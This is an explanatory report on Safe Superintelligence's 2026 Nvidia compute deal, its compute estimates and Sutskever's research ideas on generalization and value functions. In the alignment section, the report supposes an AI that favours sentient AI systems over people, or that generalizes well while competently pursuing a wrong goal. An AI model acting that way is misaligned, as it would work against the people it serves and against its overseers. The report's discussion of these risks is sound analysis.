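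Nobody has published how many chips SSI uses, so FutureSearch guessed its capacity from its funding, its small staff and its lack of customers to serve. It considers 20 to 70 megawatts plausible, and estimates that leasing AI computers costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt per year. At those prices, 20 megawatts would cost $200 million to $300 million a year, and 70 megawatts $700 million to $1.05 billion. A lab that had raised $3 billion could afford either, but the larger capacity would have used up all the money in about three or four years, even without paying salaries.

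Sutskever had told staff in July 2025 that SSI had the compute it needed, and in November he explained his reasoning to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Larger companies use much of their computing power for inference, meaning running finished models for customers. They also need engineers and salespeople, and part of their research serves product features. They split what remains for research among many projects. SSI could put everything into one direction, so he thought the gap in research compute was much smaller than the gap in funding.

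He also argued that new ideas don't need the largest computers. AlexNet used two GPUs, and "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 in any experiment. He said SSI had enough compute "to convince ourselves and anyone else" that its approach was correct.

Patel objected that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever replied that it depended on what a company did with the compute.

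Later figures only partly support Sutskever's point about inference. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. That puts 2025 spending at about $17 billion, roughly a third of which went to experiments by Patel's figure. Most of OpenAI's compute therefore probably went elsewhere, but the experiments still cost nearly twice as much as SSI had raised since its founding. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) uses a very different split in an example of how an AI company might report its compute, with 64% going to research on new capabilities and only 19% to customers. These numbers are illustrative, but if the real split at a leading lab is similar, Sutskever's argument mostly fails.

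Sutskever's remarks to Patel fit with the 2026 deal. He said that much more compute helps a company that wants to build the very best system rather than prove an idea. Patel pointed out that the transformer became the standard design only after researchers tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. SSI described the same step when it announced that its research was "worth scaling".

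### Inside a Vera Rubin system

Nvidia sells Vera Rubin mainly as a rack, a cabinet of chips that work together as one machine. The standard version, called NVL72, holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera central processors. Nvidia published the following figures in early 2026:

| Part | What it does | Nvidia's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPU | Does most of the arithmetic | Up to 35,000 teraflops in training, at 4-bit precision |
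| GPU memory (HBM4) | Holds the numbers the GPU is working on | 288 gigabytes per GPU, read at 22 terabytes a second |
| Vera processor | Prepares data and coordinates the GPUs | 88 cores |
| NVLink connections | Carry results between GPUs in the rack | 3.6 terabytes a second per GPU |

Memory speed matters because a GPU often finishes its arithmetic before the next numbers arrive. The connections between GPUs matter because the largest models do not fit on one chip. Each GPU holds part of the model and has to exchange results with the others many times during every training step. Network cards and switches connect the racks to each other, but these connections are slower than those between GPUs within a rack.

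A Rubin GPU reaches 35,000 teraflops only with 4-bit numbers, which are often too coarse for training. It reaches about 17,500 teraflops with 8-bit numbers and about 4,000 with 16-bit numbers. This makes it 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, while earlier chips were about twice as fast. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI training runs, commented on this unusual gap under a post by backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. SSI would therefore get much more out of its new computer if its methods work with 8-bit numbers, though an unusual method might not.

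Nvidia began production shipments of Vera Rubin systems only around the time of the SSI deal, and other customers were already waiting. Thinking Machines agreed with Nvidia in March 2026 to deploy at least one gigawatt of the systems, starting in early 2027, according to FutureSearch. Ineffable Intelligence, a London lab led by the AlphaGo researcher David Silver, is to get one of the largest Vera Rubin clusters on Google Cloud. Anthropic and OpenAI are also waiting for systems.

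Google is also a large buyer of Nvidia chips. In an April 2026 post quoted by SQ Magazine, Nvidia said that Google Cloud's Vera Rubin service, A5X, would scale up to nearly a million Rubin GPUs. SSI could rent its Nvidia computer from Google, which already supplies its TPUs, but it is not known whether it does.

### What $5 billion could buy or rent

In May 2026, Thinking Machines ordered 5,000 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, the generation before Rubin, for $471.7 million. FutureSearch estimates that they draw about 0.01 gigawatts, which implies a purchase price of roughly $47 billion per gigawatt. The power figure is heavily rounded, so the true price could be much higher or lower, and Vera Rubin may cost more.

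At $47 billion per gigawatt, $5 billion buys 106 megawatts. If SSI rents at FutureSearch's prices instead, the same money pays for

- 333 to 500 megawatts for one year, or
- 111 to 167 megawatts for three years.

Three years of renting therefore costs about the same as buying, or somewhat less. A buyer still has the computers at the end, though old ones, but may also have to pay for a building and electricity. Renting suits a lab with a few dozen employees better, because somebody else runs the data center.

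Nvidia's $5 billion would not easily cover the top of FutureSearch's range, whether SSI rents or buys its compute. FutureSearch puts a tenfold increase at roughly 0.2 to 0.6 gigawatts, though ten times 70 megawatts is 0.7 gigawatts. Renting 0.2 gigawatts costs $2 billion to $3 billion a year, so Nvidia's money would last about two years. At 0.7 gigawatts it would run out in six to nine months. Buying even 0.2 gigawatts would cost $9.4 billion, more than SSI is known to have ever raised. Most likely, SSI either started near 20 megawatts and will rent, or is counting operations per second, which need less power on newer chips. A hardware discount from Nvidia would also help, but there is no report of one.

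What could SSI do with about 100 megawatts? Allow 3.3 kilowatts for each Rubin GPU, including cooling and its share of the other equipment. That gives about 30,000 GPUs. The length of a training run is then

time = operations needed / (number of GPUs × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved)

AI companies often measure a training run by its total number of operations, and 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) is a common yardstick for a very large run. This estimate assumes that chips achieve 40% of their peak speed, because they spend part of their time waiting for data. At 16-bit precision, 30,000 GPUs would do 4.8 × 10^19 operations a second and finish the run in about 24 days. At 8-bit precision, it would take five and a half days.

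With a tenth of the cluster, the 16-bit run would take 240 days. A lab could in principle wait eight months for a result, but it would have no computers free for anything else, and a mistake found in the seventh month would set it back most of a year. In this example, the tenfold increase would let SSI repeat an otherwise impractical experiment every month.

### SSI next to OpenAI and Anthropic

FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* (2026) gives a median forecast of 0.29 gigawatts for SSI at the end of 2028, with a range of 0.06 to 1.09. SSI ranks second among the six young labs in the paper, behind Thinking Machines at 0.9 and ahead of Discovery Loop at 0.21, Ineffable Intelligence at 0.16, Reflection AI at 0.12 and Yann LeCun's AMI at 0.028.

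The forecast looks low beside the announcement. If SSI had 29 megawatts in July 2026 and kept its promise of a tenfold increase, it would reach 0.29 gigawatts in mid-2027, a year and a half earlier than forecast. An August version of the forecast had a median of 0.67 gigawatts, more than twice as high. The difference may be partly because FutureSearch counts only capacity that a lab owns or has contracted for its exclusive use, which may exclude some rented cloud computers. SSI's secrecy could also keep outsiders from learning about capacity that does qualify. The 0.29 gigawatts may therefore understate what SSI will be able to use.

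Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of compute in 2025 and that its internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027, OpenAI's compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year and reach about 4.8 gigawatts at the end of 2026. Epoch AI also cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts each for OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Company and date | Capacity in gigawatts |
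|---|---|
| SSI before the deal (guess) | 0.02–0.07 |
| SSI in mid-2027, if it grows tenfold | 0.2–0.7 |
| SSI at the end of 2028 (median forecast) | 0.29 |
| Thinking Machines at the end of 2028 (median forecast) | 0.9 |
| OpenAI in 2025 | 1.9 |
| OpenAI at the end of 2026 (interpolated) | 4.8 |
| OpenAI at the end of 2027 (internal forecast, read as 12) | 12 |

OpenAI thus has about 17 times as much capacity in late 2026 as FutureSearch expects SSI to have two years later, and Anthropic is probably in a similar position. SSI would still narrow the relative gap. If it started at 20 megawatts, OpenAI had about 150 times as much in mid-2026. Because OpenAI is also growing, a tenfold increase at SSI would reduce that ratio only to about 38 by mid-2027. OpenAI spends $5 billion on compute in about five weeks.

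### Moving from TPUs to GPUs

No source says that SSI will stop using Google's TPUs, which Google continues to improve. Bloomberg's *Google Cloud Debuts New AI Chips, Tools for Building Agents* (2026) reports that Google introduced separate chips for training models (TPU 8t) and running them (TPU 8i) in April 2026. SSI could have kept expanding its compute with TPUs if it had found the money.

How hard the move will be depends on how SSI writes its programs, which it has not disclosed. Researchers usually describe a neural network in a framework such as JAX or PyTorch, and a compiler translates the description into instructions for a particular chip. Both frameworks work on TPUs and GPUs, so ordinary code mostly carries over.

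The parts that make training fast carry over less well. Engineers write small programs called kernels to run fast on one kind of chip, and a kernel tuned for a TPU needs rewriting for a GPU. This could be more work for SSI than for a lab with conventional models. Nvidia and others already provide fast GPU kernels for the standard transformer, but nobody outside SSI can have tuned one for a method SSI keeps secret.

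SSI's engineers would also have to divide the work among the chips in a new way. Google can link up to 9,216 Ironwood TPUs in one pod, while Nvidia's fastest connections join the 72 GPUs in a rack. A program that exchanges data freely across thousands of TPUs might run slowly on GPUs until the engineers rearrange it to keep most of the traffic within each rack.

Finally, the two kinds of chip round numbers slightly differently, and these small differences can grow over a long training run. A careful lab repeats some old experiments on the new chips and checks that the results match before it trusts larger experiments. For a team of a few dozen people, all this work could take weeks or months of a 12-month schedule, although the team can start on rented GPUs before the Vera Rubin systems arrive.

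Larger labs commonly use both kinds of chip. Anthropic trains on Google's TPUs and Amazon's chips and has also committed to Nvidia's. SSI could keep its TPUs for small experiments that already run on them and use the Nvidia computer for the big ones. It would then have to maintain two versions of some of its code, but would have a second supplier to bargain with.

### How much compute matters to a small lab

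*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a December 2026 article by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, suggests that SSI's future computer would be large enough to train an excellent model. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He credits rapid progress in algorithms. The figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. Under the assumptions above, a 100-megawatt cluster could perform 10^26 operations in 24 days.

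Some of the improvement came from those later stages. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. The difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's o3, the successor to the o1 model credited to Sutskever, scored 149, against 137 for GPT-4.5, which had done better in the first stage. The companies tested their models differently, so the comparisons are loose. Still, a lab with the right training method can apparently beat one with a stronger starting model.

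This is good news for SSI, but less so than it looks, because the word "most" in Anthropic's statement probably excludes the strongest models. Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 operations without contradicting the statement. He guesses that the company's next big model will need about 1.5 × 10^27 operations in its first stage, which would take the 100-megawatt cluster a year at 16-bit precision.

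Anthropic may also get more out of each operation than SSI could. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that compute remains an important foundation for AI research. SSI doesn't have Anthropic's methods, and outsiders can't judge whether its own are better.

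That last point is the main reason SSI needs a bigger computer. The final training run is only part of what a model costs, because researchers first have to find the algorithms that make the run so efficient, and most of the ideas they try don't work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this process, which he takes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

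software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labor here includes the work of both people and AI systems. If SSI's labor stays the same and its research compute grows tenfold, its progress speeds up by a factor of 10^0.45, or 2.8. This gain is large but well short of tenfold because the same researchers still have to come up with the experiments. A rival with 17 times SSI's research compute and the same labor would progress 3.6 times as fast, and OpenAI and Anthropic have far more researchers than SSI.

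The formula also bears on Levy's preference for a small team with a big computer. Doubling the compute makes progress 37% faster, while doubling the labor makes it 46% faster and is probably much cheaper for a lab of about 50 people. Levy could answer that the next 50 people would not be as good as the first, or that a larger team would leak. He could also fairly say that the formula describes steady improvement at a large lab and has no term for what SSI is betting on, a single idea that makes everyone else's method obsolete.

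Researchers may need a lot of compute to recognize a very good idea, because some algorithms help little or even do harm in small training runs and become useful only in large ones. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of a network works on each input. In the example, it improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 operations and fourfold in a run of 10^25. A researcher who tested it only at the small scale could easily drop it.

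This weakens Sutskever's 2025 claim that SSI already had enough compute to prove its approach, at least for methods that behave this way. It also shows that the new computer would help most with testing ideas at large scale. A run of 10^25 operations would take two and a half days on the 100-megawatt cluster and 24 days on a tenth of it, so SSI could test about a dozen ideas a month at that scale, up from one.

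## What SSI is researching beyond today's language models

SSI has never published a paper, and neither it nor Nvidia has described the method the new computer will scale up. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) noted in August that the lab's website had long offered only a short mission statement and a link for job applicants. Sutskever gave his fullest account of his thinking in *Ilya Sutskever*, Patel's podcast interview of 25 November 2025, but withheld the central idea.

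### What SSI has said and what others infer

In their joint release, Nvidia and SSI wrote that the lab had spent two years on "a new research direction" toward AI that is powerful and "robustly aligned." The release does not include the remark about overlooked aspects of the brain that The Decoder reported. 卜's *前OpenAI首席科学家获英伟达"重仓"，安全超级智能迎来算力飞跃* attributed that remark to a statement by Sutskever.

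These phrases rule out very little. A new direction could be a new kind of neural network or a new way to train a familiar kind. The remark about the brain is less specific than it seems, because Sutskever looks to the brain when judging most ideas. He told Patel that he looks for beauty, simplicity and "correct inspiration from the brain." His example was the artificial neuron, which he considers a good idea because the brain has so many neurons, whereas its folds probably don't matter.

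Journalists have guessed at what SSI is researching. CTech contrasted its direction with the industry's focus on larger models. 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, went further and wrote that SSI wants a technical route completely different from existing language models. Sutskever has claimed only "a different technical approach," which could still mean training a language model in an unusual way. When rumors of a first SSI model spread in August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) predicted a language model of that kind.

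SSI sounded more confident at the time of the deal than it had in the interview. In November 2025, Sutskever said he wanted to investigate some promising ideas to "see if they are indeed promising or not." He reported good progress over the past year but said the lab needed more. Eight months later, he called the research worthy of scaling. Some experiment probably went well in between, but SSI also had a reason to sound more confident because it needed money for a bigger computer.

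### From scaling back to research

Sutskever divides recent AI history into two periods. The age of research lasted roughly from 2012 to 2020, when researchers tried many ideas to see what worked. The age of scaling followed, from about 2020 to 2025, as companies put more and more computing power into one recipe.

That recipe was pre-training, the first stage in making a language model, in which a network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Researchers had found that its prediction errors shrink in a regular way as the network, the data and the compute grow, roughly as

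error ∝ compute^(−b)

If b were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the error by about 11%, and a hundred times by about 21%. These gains are small for the money, but they are predictable, which Sutskever thinks is why companies loved the recipe. A company knows it will get a better model if it buys more computers, but it may get nothing from hiring researchers. In his view, everyone in the industry ended up doing the same thing, and there were more companies than ideas.

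Sutskever gave two reasons why this period was ending. The supply of text is finite, so pre-training will eventually run out of data, and models are already so large that making them a hundred times larger would help but not transform everything. Companies had begun to move their compute to reinforcement learning. He pointed out that this uses a lot of compute for each bit of learning, because a model may have to produce a very long attempt at a task to receive one score.

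Sutskever has not always stressed new ideas this much. An interview he gave Patel while he was OpenAI's chief scientist included a segment titled "New ideas are overrated." His change of view may reflect what happened to pre-training. The new view also suits his company, which has far fewer computers than OpenAI and can hope to win only if ideas matter more than size.

### Two students and the problem of generalization

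Sutskever starts his case for a new approach by asking why language models in late 2025 did very well on hard tests but had much less effect on the economy than their scores suggested. In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug in a program. The model apologizes but introduces a second bug, and when the user complains about that one, it brings back the first.

Part of Sutskever's explanation is that AI companies, perhaps unintentionally, design training tasks to resemble the tests they want their models to do well on. He thinks this is a problem because skill at those tasks carries over poorly to others, and he compared two students to explain why.

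Sutskever described one student who wants to be the best competitive programmer, practices for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, and another who practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second will probably have the better career. Sutskever said language models are a more extreme version of the first student, because companies collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

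The second student is better at generalization, which means handling situations unlike those seen in training. The analogy describes this missing ability but does not explain it. When Patel asked what the student had been doing before the 100 hours, Sutskever could only answer that some people have "it."

Sutskever thinks models generalize "dramatically worse than people" and calls the gap very fundamental. He also means sample efficiency, or how much a learner gets from each example. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, without anyone scoring every maneuver. A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the text used in pre-training and knows far less than a language model but, by his account, understands what they know more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make.

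Hundreds of millions of years of evolution shaped human vision and movement, so a teenager learning to drive doesn't start from nothing. Sutskever accepts this. He recalled being obsessed with cars at five and thinks he could already recognize them well enough to drive. But he argues that evolution can't have prepared people for mathematics or programming, which are too recent. If people also learn those quickly and reliably, they must have a better general method of learning.

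This argument is reasonable but has a weak step. Programming is new, but it may draw on much older abilities such as planning, language and a sense of cause and effect, so an inherited head start could still explain a good part of the human advantage. Sutskever himself raised the possibility that human neurons do more computing than researchers assume. If so, an AI system might need much more computing power to learn as people do.

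When Patel asked how to build such a learner, Sutskever said he had many opinions but could not share them, because "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely." He thinks such a learner is possible because people learn that way.

### What other researchers have found about generalization

None of the recent studies on this question comes from SSI, but several support the general direction of Sutskever's claim.

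*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) used the number game, in which a player sees one or more numbers that fit a hidden rule and judges which others fit it. After one example, people's answers were close to those of a Bayesian model, a standard statistical account of how to weigh possible rules. A GPT model's answers were much further off after one example but about as close as people's after four.

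*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) shows a different form of the gap. People and language models chose their own goals and had to find the combination of ingredients that achieved them. During the learning phase, people picked the right combination with an average probability of 0.40, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better. In the test that followed, people averaged 0.64 and most of the models scored lower, with especially sharp drops for GPT-5 and Qwen3. This looks a lot like the first student, who does very well in practice but falls short of expectations afterward.

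Models also have trouble applying a method they have learned to problems presented in a different form. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on problems written as code or graphs did not reliably help models solve the same problems in plain language. A second round of training, on plain language, fixed much of this. People can often transfer a method this way after very little exposure. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) found that models did consistently worse in passive sentences than in active ones, and concluded that they rely more on meaning than people do when they generalize. Lappin (2026) reviewed research on language and reasoning in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* and concluded that models mostly learn reasoning tasks less efficiently than people.

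"Dramatically worse" is still too strong for this evidence. A model that needs four examples where a person needs one is only modestly worse. In the ingredient task, people also generalized poorly, averaging 0.15 when the test went beyond what they had practiced, though most models did worse. Some of the models tested were also well behind the best of late 2026. The studies show that people and models generalize differently and that people often need less practice, but not that closing the gap requires a new kind of AI.

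### Emotions as a value function

Sutskever's most specific suggestion was that emotions may give people a quick sense of whether they are doing well, and that evolution may have built this sense in. He drew this from a medical case he had read about, in which brain damage left a man without any emotions. The man still spoke well and solved small puzzles, but he became terrible at making decisions. He took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial choices.

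One case is thin support for that. Sutskever gave no name or source, and an injury that removes emotion may also damage planning. He may nevertheless be right that the closest thing in AI is a value function, a learned estimate of how well things will turn out from the present situation:

V(s) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here, s is the situation, and r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at the next three steps. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Expected" means the average over everything that might happen if the learner keeps behaving as it does now.

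If a task has 1,000 steps and ends with a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure, then with γ at 1, V(s) is the probability of success from that point. For a task this long, γ has to be very close to 1, because at 0.99 a reward 1,000 steps away would count for only about 0.004% of its size.

After each step, the learner compares its new estimate with its old one:

error signal = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

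where s′ is the new situation and r is any reward received on the way there. Suppose the learner takes a wrong turn at step 300, and its estimated chance of success falls from 0.6 to 0.1. It receives no reward at that step, so with γ at 1 the signal is 0 + 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. The learner can mark that step as a mistake at once, without working through the remaining 700. A chess player who has just lost a piece does the same, in Sutskever's example, and doesn't need to finish the game to know that something went wrong.

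Many language models learn without this help. Under a common method called GRPO, a model attempts the same problem several times, and the training program compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure −0.25, before some rescaling. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt gets the same credit. In the example above, the 299 good steps before the wrong turn get the same penalty as the wrong turn.

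This still works with enough attempts, because good steps appear more often in the successful ones. Sutskever told Patel that anything a value function does, AI can also do without one, "just more slowly." He considers poor generalization the deeper problem, so describing SSI as a company building better value functions would leave out what he called most fundamental.

### Why value functions are hard to learn

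Patel raised a practical objection from a paper by the Chinese lab DeepSeek on its R1 reasoning model. An attempt is hard to judge midway because a model may start with a bad idea, notice the error and recover. Sutskever answered that the objection showed a lack of faith in deep learning and that he fully expected value functions to be useful.

Research published since then, again by other groups, suggests that both had a point. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined an attempt where a model wrongly claimed that an equation had only one solution. They estimated the true effect of each step by having the model continue from that point many times and counting the successes. The false claim cut the chance of success by 0.992, but the value function, a second network trained to estimate that chance, predicted a rise of 0.036. Over many such changes, it got the direction right 50.3%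 of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, about what chance would give. *OPPO* (2026) cites an earlier finding that learned value functions barely beat a random baseline on long chains of reasoning.

A larger network does not seem to solve the problem. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained value functions with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, ten times at each size, and the average error was similar at every size. They suspect the usual design is at fault because it makes each estimate in a single pass through the network. A single pass allows only a fixed number of calculations in a row, and some estimates may need more.

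Their own version writes out its reasoning, then rates the chance of success from 0 to 10. They also give it the learner's usual success rate, because a weak model may be unable to finish a partial proof that a strong one would complete. Even GPT-5 made poor estimates when it had too little information about the model it was judging. With the new value function, the learner needed fewer attempts and kept improving after other methods had leveled off. However, each estimate takes more computing because the network has to write out its reasoning first.

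Wang and colleagues found a cheaper improvement. A standard value function estimates each situation separately, while theirs adds up the effects of successive steps. They justify this with Bayes' rule, which gives

odds after the step = odds before × (how common the step is in successes / how common it is in failures)

In the 1,000-step example, the odds of success fall from 1.5 (0.6 to 0.4) to 0.11 (0.1 to 0.9), so the wrong turn must be 13.5 times as common in attempts that fail from that point as in attempts that succeed. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the network can keep a running total.

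This raised two small language models' mathematics scores by 7.0 and 8.4 points. In a separate comparison, the new value function predicted the direction of change correctly 52.7% of the time, against 50.7% for a standard one trained with the same objective. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from noise in the estimates of the true effect, but it is still striking that such a poor value function helps at all. An accurate one could help much more, as Sutskever expects.

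*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) argues that methods such as GRPO already pass a signal resembling a value function through the network during training, even though they have no separate value function. That would explain why they work better than classical theory predicts, but it would also leave less for a separate value function to add. Either way, other groups are publishing fast on the one technical idea Sutskever was willing to discuss, so any advantage SSI has is probably in what he would not discuss.

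### A fast learner instead of a finished expert

If generalization is the main problem, a superintelligence doesn't have to know everything when it is released. Sutskever thinks the terms "AGI" and "pre-training" misled people on this point. Pre-training makes a model better at nearly everything at once, so researchers came to imagine a finished mind that could already do every job. By that standard, he said, a human is not an AGI, because people lack most knowledge and learn what they need.

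Sutskever pictures something more like "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go." It would start work as a programmer or a doctor and learn the job through trial and error. This requires continual learning, which means the system keeps learning after release without losing what it already knows. He thought a system that learns as well as a person and then surpasses people would take 5 to 20 years to build, which would put its arrival between late 2030 and late 2045.

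Patel pointed out that copying would make such a learner far more powerful than any person, because people can't merge what they have learned. If a thousand copies each spent a month in a different job and the company could combine what they learned, one model would gain about 83 years of experience. He thought the model could become superintelligent in practice without ever improving its own program. Sutskever agreed that very rapid economic growth was possible but thought the size and slowness of the world would limit it somewhat.

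Patel and Sutskever disagreed about who would benefit. Patel thought the first company with such a learner might take over one job after another. Sutskever expected competitors to specialize, because a rival would not want to repeat what another company's AI had already learned about, say, litigation. Patel answered that a company well ahead of the others could learn every job itself. His argument was the stronger one, since Sutskever called it valid and countered only with a strong intuition that things would go differently.

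Others also believe that something is missing from today's models. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has started Oak Lab, a company that aims to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He also calls catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old, "totally curable." His view deserves some weight because he has thought about learning for decades, but he now has a company to promote, and Sequoia is an investor in SSI.

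### An AI that cares for sentient life

The release's phrase "robustly aligned" also appears in the interview, where Sutskever proposed building AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically," meaning beings that can feel. He thinks this may be easier than making an AI care about people alone, because the AI will be sentient itself. People seem to understand others partly with the same brain circuits they use to understand themselves, and he suggested that empathy, including for animals, arises because this reuse is efficient. An AI that modeled others the way it models itself might come to care about them too.

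Patel objected that such an AI might not put people first. There could one day be trillions of AI systems, and if they are sentient, they will make up nearly all sentient life. With 8 trillion of them and 8 billion people, people would be 0.1% of those the AI cared about. Sutskever conceded that his criterion might not be the best one, but he wanted it on a short list of ideas that companies could use when the time came.

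The premise that AI will be sentient is also open to doubt, because there is no accepted test for sentience. The comparison with animals isn't very reassuring either, since many people who feel for animals still eat them. Sutskever admitted that human empathy for animals may not be strong enough.

He himself raised another danger, that a very powerful system that cared single-mindedly for sentient life might do things people would hate. He said it would help to limit the power of the strongest systems, although he didn't know how. He also wondered whether companies should avoid building an AI that pursues one reward endlessly. People tire of one reward and move on to another, which keeps them from taking any single aim too far.

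For the long run, he considered giving everyone a personal AI that earns money and argues politics on its owner's behalf, but he worried that people would then read the AI's reports and stop taking part in anything. His alternative, which he said he didn't like, was to connect human brains to AI so that people would understand whatever the AI understood.

Even if researchers chose the perfect goal for an AI, they would still need to work out how to give it that goal. Evolution did something similar by making people care about their social standing, and Sutskever finds it mysterious how. Genes can connect the sensor for smell to a reward, but there is no sensor for social standing, so the brain has to work it out. He once guessed that evolution might mark a fixed place in the brain where such judgments happen, but he now rejects the idea because children who lose half their brain still develop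 all the usual regions in the other half.

Sutskever hopes that better generalization will also help with alignment. An AI may be fragile both in how it learns human values and in how it pursues them, and he asked whether both failures might be cases of unreliable generalization. If so, SSI could work on safety and capabilities together, as it has promised to do since its founding.

That may be only partly right. Better generalization should help an AI understand what people want in unfamiliar situations, but an AI could understand a value without acting on it, just as a swindler can understand honesty. An AI that had learned the wrong goal and generalized well would pursue that goal more competently. SSI has published nothing that shows how its approach would prevent this.

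### Whether scaling has run its course

Sutskever told Patel that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out." Models would keep improving, he said, but would still not become the kind of learner he has in mind. He expected their makers to earn stupendous revenue while progress stalled, so strong sales by OpenAI or Anthropic would not prove him wrong. Some of the press made his view sound more extreme. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever*, for example, has him arguing that scaling "has hit a wall."

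A year later, language models showed little sign of petering out, so it was wrong to conclude from the November interview that they were nearly finished. By late 2026 they had solved famous open problems in mathematics and could often complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. The episode *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) was subtitled "We're nowhere near the ceiling."

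Scaling alone doesn't explain the progress either, since Kaplan says much of Anthropic's came from better algorithms. Sutskever had predicted a return to research with big computers, which fairly describes what happened. But he expected gains from the existing approach to dwindle, and the large labs found plenty by doing research within it.

The best defense of Sutskever's view is that mathematics and programming suit the hardworking first student. A computer can check a proof or test a program, so a lab can let a model practice millions of times and reward every success. Much other work can't be checked this way. A new manager, for example, learns from a few ambiguous months that nobody can repeat a million times. On this view, the 2026 results show how far massive practice can go but are weak evidence of whether models have become good at learning from a few examples.

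That reply is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a defender can attribute any new success to practice. A better test would be to give a model an unfamiliar job, with no training tasks designed for it, and compare its progress with that of a capable new employee over the same number of hours. If models built with existing methods kept up, Sutskever's main claim would be wrong.

SSI could also lose even if Sutskever is right about generalization. First, a lab pays to train a model only once and can then run any number of copies, so it may be able to afford a model that learns far less efficiently than a person. Second, such a model may still be good enough at AI research to help OpenAI or Anthropic discover the more efficient method first. Sutskever expects competitors to start looking for a different approach as soon as one company shows that it is possible.

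Forecasters still disagree about how far existing methods will go. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil put the chance at around 20%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, which would leave SSI only months with its new computer. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, well within Sutskever's range.

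## The first model that was expected in August 2026

In early August 2026, soon after the Nvidia deal, the investor Gavin Baker said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that SSI would launch its first model that month. SSI never confirmed this, and August ended without a launch. By then the press was reporting that SSI seemed to have solved continual learning.

### How the rumor grew

Baker founded Atreides Management, an investment firm that Globes lists among SSI's backers. That made him a better source than most, but SSI had told even its backers little, and shareholders benefit when people expect a breakthrough. FutureSearch treated his claim as secondhand.

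Anonymous posts soon added a method, test-time training, in which a model changes some of its own weights while it processes an input. On about 25 August, Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had just gained access to a new model and that its release would be the most important of the year. He named neither the model nor its maker. Later that day, the AI commentator Andrew Curran passed on what he called an unverified rumor that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. A similar claim had circulated on X in January.

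机器之心 explained why people connected these posts to SSI. Andreessen Horowitz is an SSI investor, so Casado could plausibly have had early access, and continual learning matched the eager 15-year-old that Sutskever had described to Patel. Both points fit other labs nearly as well, because Andreessen Horowitz backs many AI companies and plenty of researchers work on continual learning.

On 26 August, Globes reported, citing Baker, that SSI intended to launch a language model "by early next week." The following Monday was the last day of August, so Globes was probably rewording Baker's original prediction. The article added that, according to some experts, people close to Sutskever were already testing the model.

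It also quoted an unnamed senior researcher at the University of Toronto, who had tried a model from an anonymous company and was amazed that it knew everything the researcher had written in the past 15 years. This is weak evidence of a new way of learning, because the model could have found those writings with a good search tool or been trained on them.

### Which model Casado meant

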